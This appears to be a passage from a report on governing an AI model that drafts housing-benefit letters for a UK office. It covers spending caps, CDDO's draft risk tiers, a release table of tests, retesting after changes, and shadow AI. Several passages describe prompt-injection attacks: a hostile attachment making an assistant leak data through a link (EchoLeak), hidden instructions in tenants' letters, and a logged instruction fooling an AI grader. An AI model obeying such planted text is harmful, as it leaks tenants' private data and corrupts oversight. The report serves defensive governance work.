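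Staff will also look for ways around a cap. Some company employees do their early drafting in Microsoft 365 Copilot because it doesn't count against their token budget. Staff in a public office might turn to personal accounts, where the office has no access controls or audit trail.

When the budget runs out, the software should put each unfinished letter into the caseworkers' ordinary queue with its original date, so that the tenant doesn't lose her place. It also has to stop the agent at a safe point. If it stopped the agent between closing an old claim and opening the new one, the tenant would have no claim.

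If the assistant stops for the last week of the month, about 500 letters go back to the caseworkers. At an extra 20 minutes each, the letters take 167 hours, or four or five people working full time that week, and cost about £4,200 at £25 an hour. The model would have processed them for $325. A cap that regularly stops ordinary work therefore costs more than it saves, and the office should set it high enough that only loops, attacks and real changes in demand reach it. The office also needs to keep enough trained staff and a working phone line, which is difficult if it justified buying the assistant by cutting both.

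### Whether falling prices make caps unnecessary

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the 65-cent letter would cost 5 cents next year, and the housing office might reasonably question whether it needs limits.

One reason is that agents use more tokens. McKinsey estimates that agent workflows use 5 to 30 times as many as a simple chatbot query. If the office switched to an agent that used five times as many tokens per letter as it uses now, each letter would cost 25 cents next year, still less than today. At 30 times as many, it would cost $1.50, more than double today's price. The number of tasks can grow too. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted by Fortune, argues that companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents, which raises their total spending. In a McKinsey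 survey of 120 companies, 93% had exceeded their AI budgets.

Epoch's figure also describes a fixed level of ability, whereas many organisations keep moving to the newest model. Another article in Fortune (2026) reported that the average price businesses paid for OpenAI's tokens had fallen 38% since 1 August, and for Anthropic's 22%. But each company's average had jumped earlier in the year when it released a new model, then come down again. The housing office will get most of the 13-fold saving only if it keeps using a model that is already good enough for its letters.

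Falling prices weaken the case for rationing ordinary use, since 20 extra questions from a caseworker will soon cost almost nothing. They help much less with a loop, which continues until something stops it. The office can therefore set its budgets in dollars, which buy more tokens as prices fall, and keep a fixed limit on steps.

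## Deciding whether to go live: the UK reference operating model

Once an office has chosen its controls and set its spending limits, somebody has to decide whether the whole system is good enough for real claims. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026) sets out the UK government's draft procedure for this decision. The procedure, called a reference operating model, combines risk tiers, numerical pass marks and named decision-makers.

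### A draft and an official playbook

The operating model comes from the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), a technology unit that became part of the Government Digital Service in 2025. The model is labelled version 1.0, May 2026, and has no named individual author. CDDO describes the rules as "centrally endorsed" and tells departments not to redefine the main ones. But the index page that links to the model, CDDO's *AI Technology Enablement*, has a notice that it is an alpha version and "not an official GOV.UK page". The notice was still there in December 2026, so departments can borrow from the model but can't treat it as settled government policy.

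The official guidance is the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, which the UK Government (2025) wrote for all public bodies. The draft's nine categories of risk have also gained official status, because they match those in the UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), published on GOV.UK in September. Public bodies are still responsible for their own security, data protection and assurance, as the National Audit Office points out in its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026).

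### What the draft requires

CDDO sorts systems into four tiers, each with its own evidence and minimum scores:

| Tier | Typical use | Main evidence | Accuracy, at least | Unsupported claims, at most | Accuracy gap between groups, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Internal lookups | Basic tests, usage logs | 70% | 10% | 15 points |
| R2 | Drafting assistants | Wider tests, bias check, light attack testing | 85% | 5% | 10 points |
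| R3 | Benefits triage, advice with real consequences | Formal validation with subject experts, full attack testing | 92% | 2% | 5 points |
| R4 | Decisions with legal consequences, vulnerable people | Independent assurance, external audit | 95% | 1% | 3 points |

A service that falls below a minimum has to pause. Numerical minimums are better than a promise of "high accuracy", but they depend on choosing the right tier. The housing-benefit assistant could fit three tiers, because it drafts letters (R2), helps process benefit claims (R3), and affects the legal entitlements of people who are often vulnerable (R4). Canada's impact levels come from a published score, whereas under CDDO's draft the service's own manager, who may be the person most eager to launch, is accountable for choosing the tier.

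Ten principles apply at every tier: user need, proportionate controls, human control, transparency, fairness, security, privacy, evidence, reliability and accountability. CDDO turns some of them into specific duties. For example, human control means a named person can pause, override or roll back any AI component in use.

A service passes through a pilot, a "managed beta" with limited users, a beta with real users, and live operation. In the pilot, the team has to compare the AI with a non-AI alternative. It needs a privacy assessment and a rollback plan for the managed beta, and must have rehearsed the rollback by the end of the beta. For live operation, it also needs a plan in case the supplier fails. These stages address the National Audit Office's warning about pilots drifting into live use without proper controls.

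The senior responsible owner (SRO), the official who answers for the service as a whole, is accountable for the decision to go live. In CDDO's table of responsibilities, the SRO only has to consult the department's assurance board, but elsewhere CDDO has the board approve the launch. A department should settle this before the SRO and the board disagree. It could, for instance, let the board block a launch but leave approval to the SRO.

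Responsibility for incidents is clearer. The service manager is accountable, and on-call engineers do the work. CDDO lists triggers for a pause, including any highest-severity incident and spending above 1.5 times the amount in the business case. A sensible rule would let the on-call engineer pause the system alone at 2 a.m. but require the SRO's agreement to restart it.

### What the official guidance requires

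The Playbook also has ten principles, but no tiers or pass marks. It tells organisations to manage AI through a new governance board or an existing one with an AI expert, and to go ahead only if the potential benefits outweigh the risks. Teams should keep an inventory of their AI systems, establish who may change a model's code, and be able to roll back an update. Central departments must also publish a record of algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, but councils, which run most housing benefit, are only encouraged to do so.

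The Playbook is more specific than the draft on security. Under its rules, a person must review any destructive or irreversible action by generative AI, including sending emails and modifying records. For the housing assistant, this would cover recording a new phone number as well as cutting a benefit.

The Playbook also rates the likelihood and impact of sample attacks. In one, a hostile email attachment makes an office assistant put private data into a link, and the data leaks when the software loads a preview. The UK Government rated this attack as low likelihood and high impact. Four months later, Aim Security published EchoLeak, a very similar attack. After three demonstrations against Copilot, the low likelihood rating is hard to defend, even though there are no known victims.

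Under the risk toolkit's method for such ratings, a team scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the two scores, and compares the result with a risk appetite that the department's board should ideally have approved. The result depends heavily on what the team counts as one event. Suppose 1% of 400 benefit cuts a month are wrong, and the team gives a wrongful cut an impact of 4. For a single cut, the likelihood of error is below 5%, which scores 1, so the risk is 4. For the whole month, the chance of at least one wrongful cut is 98%, which scores 5, so the risk is 20. The office should score the whole caseload, because that is what it is about to approve.

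If a risk is too high, the UK Government's options are to avoid it, limit it, transfer it to someone better placed to manage it, or accept it. The housing office could reasonably take its authority from the Playbook, its scoring method from the toolkit and its pass marks from CDDO's draft.

### The release table

Suppose the office places its assistant in R3 because a caseworker approves every cut. It sets the pass marks before testing and gets the results below. All the numbers are illustrative, although the 92% comes from CDDO's draft.

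| Objective | Control | Test | Pass mark | Result | Residual risk | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official sources | Model answers from current rules and cites them | Experts check drafts for 400 old letters | 92% correct and complete | 380 (95%): pass | About 1 draft in 20 is wrong | Head of benefits |
| Access and records | Search uses the caseworker's permissions and logs every file | Testers try 500 forbidden files and compare 500 permitted lookups with the log | No file opened, no log entry missing | None: pass | Some files have the wrong permissions | Information risk owner |
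| Human decision | Caseworker approves every cut | Ten caseworkers review 400 old cases, 100 of them with wrong drafts | 80 of 100 caught | 55: **fail** | Wrongful cuts reach tenants | Nobody: head of benefits refuses |
| Hostile text | Model that reads letters has no tools, and software removes links | Outside specialists send 300 hostile letters | No forbidden action, no data sent out | None: pass | False figures, new kinds of attack | Information risk owner |
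| Spending | Limits of 30 steps a letter and $180 a day | Testers create a loop and a flood of requests | Software stops both at the limit | Stopped: pass | Letters wait when the cap is reached | Finance director |

Each risk goes to someone with the authority to refuse it, and the SRO then decides whether to go live based on the whole table of risks. The supplier and the project manager shouldn't accept any of these risks, because both want the launch.

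With 380 correct drafts out of 400, the assistant's true grounding rate is probably between 92.4% and 96.7%, so it passes even after allowing for chance. A score of 188 out of 200, or 94%, would also have met the threshold, but the true rate could have been as low as 90%. CDDO asks for this margin of error only at R4. Checking the limit on gaps between groups takes even more cases. At about 94% accuracy, the office would need roughly 175 cases from each of two groups just to measure the gap to within five points either way.

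The same difficulty arises in real tests. *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES)* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Westminster City Council evaluated an assistant that answers staff questions about HR policy. An expert approved 107 of 121 answers, or 88.4%, against an 80% mark set in advance. Allowing for the margin of error, the approval rate was between 82% and 93%, so the council had good evidence that the assistant met its own mark but wouldn't have had good evidence that it met CDDO's 85% at R2. The expert also approved only 71% of answers on professional development, a weakness that the overall rate doesn't show.

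The council tested another assistant, intended for its public website, on a sample of 118 conversations, which was too small to show whether the assistant met a 95% safety mark. The council then had a language model grade 865 conversations, and the model rated 98.6% of them safe. Knights and colleagues had first compared the model's grades with those of two people on the smaller sample. That was a sensible precaution, but if 5% of those 118 conversations were unsafe, it tested the grader's ability to recognise a problem on only about six examples.

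Overall accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Westminster tested models that looked for 23 themes in residents' survey comments. The one it considered most practical was 86.5% accurate, mostly because it was good at recognising when a theme was absent. On a score that combines missed themes with false alarms, it got only 38%. Similarly, if 5% of the housing office's letters mention an eviction, an assistant that never flags one is 95% accurate, which is good enough for R4.

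### When one row fails

Suppose 20 of the 400 cuts the assistant recommends each month are wrong. If caseworkers catch 55% of them, nine wrongful cuts a month reach tenants. The office also loses its argument for R3, because in those nine cases the model has in effect made the decision. It can't fix this by lowering the pass mark to 50, and it can't transfer the risk to the supplier, whose compensation might arrive after the tenant has lost her home. It has four realistic choices:

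- **Narrow the task.** The assistant handles the other 1,600 changes, and caseworkers decide possible cuts without seeing its recommendation. At an extra 20 minutes each, 400 cases take 133 hours a month and cost about £3,300.
- **Remove a tool.** Without the update function, the assistant can't change a record, which helps against hostile text. But a caseworker who believes a wrong draft will simply type in the wrong figure herself, so this doesn't fix the failed row.
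- **Add review.** A second caseworker checks every cut, which takes another 67 hours. If she also caught 55% of the errors that reached her, the two together would catch just under 80%, still short of the mark. They would probably do worse, because a draft that fools one caseworker is likely to fool another.
- **Do not deploy.** This is the right choice if the office wanted the assistant mainly for cuts, or if it can't spare the 133 hours.

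Narrowing the task is the best option here. Ordinary software can enforce the limit by calculating the new benefit and, if it is lower than the current one, withholding the draft and sending the letter to a caseworker. The office then has to test the narrower system, including whether the check misses letters that the model misreads, because a cut misread as an increase would never reach the caseworker's queue.

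### Controls that work against each other

A change that improves one row can worsen another. To improve grounding, the office might have the search return 20 documents instead of 5 so that the search misses fewer exceptions. But if one in 1,000 documents from tenants contains a hidden instruction, the chance of including at least one rises from 0.5% to 2%. The office can avoid most of this added risk by taking the extra text from the official rules, which outsiders can't edit, rather than correspondence. The longer input also costs more.

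Full logs help auditors, but they also create a second store of personal data and preserve any hostile text. If the office later uses a language model to grade its logged conversations, as Westminster did, an instruction hidden in an old letter could cause the model to approve the answer it is grading. The grading model should therefore have no tools, and people should check a sample of its grades.

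More approvals leave less time for each. Taken literally, the Playbook's rule would require a person to review all 2,000 monthly record changes. If the office did this in the 67 hours it needs to review the 400 cuts, each change would get two minutes instead of ten. The office could make harmless changes reversible, for instance by keeping the old phone number for 30 days, so that they arguably fall outside a rule about irreversible actions. It would still want to protect any number it uses to confirm bank details.

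For these reasons, the office should rerun the tests in every row that a new control could affect.

### What reopens the decision

An approval covers the system the office tested. CDDO allows "no silent updates" at any tier and sets out how to handle different changes. The last column below applies this to the housing office:

| Change | CDDO's response at R3 | Rows to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New prompt | A change board approves it, then a small share of cases tries it first | Sources, hostile text |
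| Supplier replaces the model | Pause, revalidate, update the public record | All five |
| New documents in the search | Expert panel and a factual check | Sources, access, hostile text |
| New tool | Not listed | Access, human decision, hostile text, spending |

The missing entry for tools is a serious gap because a new tool can do more harm than a new prompt. If the assistant can send emails, an attacker who deceives the model can use them to send data out. Under CDDO's rules, an office could treat adding this tool as a configuration change, but treating it as a new release would be safer.

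The rule for new documents has the opposite problem. It sets no minimum size for a change, so correcting a spelling mistake in the benefit rules could require an expert panel. An office might reserve the panel for changes to rates or eligibility and rerun an automatic test for everything else.

When a supplier changes the model, CDDO presumes that the service will pause until the office has revalidated it. A week's pause would return about 500 letters to caseworkers. The Playbook's advice to be able to revert to the earlier version helps only if the supplier still offers that version. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give the office notice and keep the old model available for, say, 60 days while the office tests the new one.

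The decision to go live also needs reopening in some cases when the software hasn't changed. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) adds growth in user numbers and problems found in monitoring as reasons to review it. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes "if-then" triggers agreed in advance, with a full review every three or six months. For example, if tenants successfully appealed five decisions of one type in a month, the assistant would automatically stop drafting decisions of that type. Nobody has tested Xavier's framework, but agreeing on the triggers early avoids an argument during an incident.

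### Too vague and too heavy

The consultancy BCG studied ten countries and interviewed about 20 officials, regulators, suppliers and experts. It found that most governments have principles and accountable officials, but risk thresholds are often too vague to apply consistently. For example, one use was rated medium risk under a national process and high risk under the agency's own. Reviewers who are unsure what a system can do tend to call it high risk, so simple productivity tools go through the same process as systems that affect people's rights. A senior German official complained of governing low-risk uses "to within an inch of their lives". An Australian official counted 71 points at which different teams asked for the same or nearly the same information.

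BCG produced the study jointly with Salesforce, which sells AI agents to governments, and both companies gain if approval gets easier. The interviews can show that these problems exist but not how common they are. BCG also stresses the cost of delay, estimating that generative AI could bring governments $1.75 trillion a year in productivity benefits by 2033. But small time savings spread across many tasks rarely free up longer blocks of time, and the National Audit Office notes that promised productivity gains have not yet turned into substantial savings for organisations.

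Still, the complaint about vagueness is fair, since the housing assistant could fall into any of three tiers. New South Wales offers a partial remedy, having replaced a risk assessment that could take about 40 hours with structured questions that give a first answer in under 30 minutes. The questions only direct a project to the right level of review, so only projects that need no further review get the full time saving. BCG also recommends publishing examples of each risk level, which would help more than further definitions.

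CDDO's draft addresses the second complaint by letting teams use pre-approved patterns at R1 and R2 without going to a board. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025) likewise describes a testing framework from which teams choose only the modules that suit their system and its risk. But the operating model draws on a 146-question questionnaire and adds eight templates of its own, so a small council could spend longer on the paperwork than on testing whether its caseworkers notice errors.

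### Systems that nobody submits for approval

A release procedure works only for systems that somebody submits to it. In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) list ten causes of failure, including missing procurement rules, overloaded security teams and incidents for which no unit is responsible. They argue that all the other causes are worse because an employee can start using a new AI tool in minutes, while a new rule takes months or years. They also compared the ten causes with five widely used frameworks, including COBIT and two from NIST. None of the frameworks had specific controls for "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that the organisation hasn't approved.

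Salahuddin and colleagues based the comparison on their own reading, without interviews or case studies. They made at least one error, attributing an "Explain function" to NIST's AI framework that is not among the four functions their paper lists. Their ratings are also strict, since the security standard ISO 27001 has general rules on acceptable use and cloud services that an office could apply to an unapproved chatbot. They did not assess CDDO's draft, which would probably do little better because its tiers and tests start with a service that already has an owner.

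Shadow AI is also a reason to take the complaint about over-governance seriously, since several of BCG's interviewees saw it as a growing concern where the official route is slow or difficult. If the housing office takes six months to approve a tool for rewording letters, some caseworkers will paste tenants' letters into a personal account, where none of the five controls applies. The office can reduce that risk by approving a basic drafting tool within days, with clear limits on what staff may enter, and keeping the long review for the assistant that can change a tenant's benefit.
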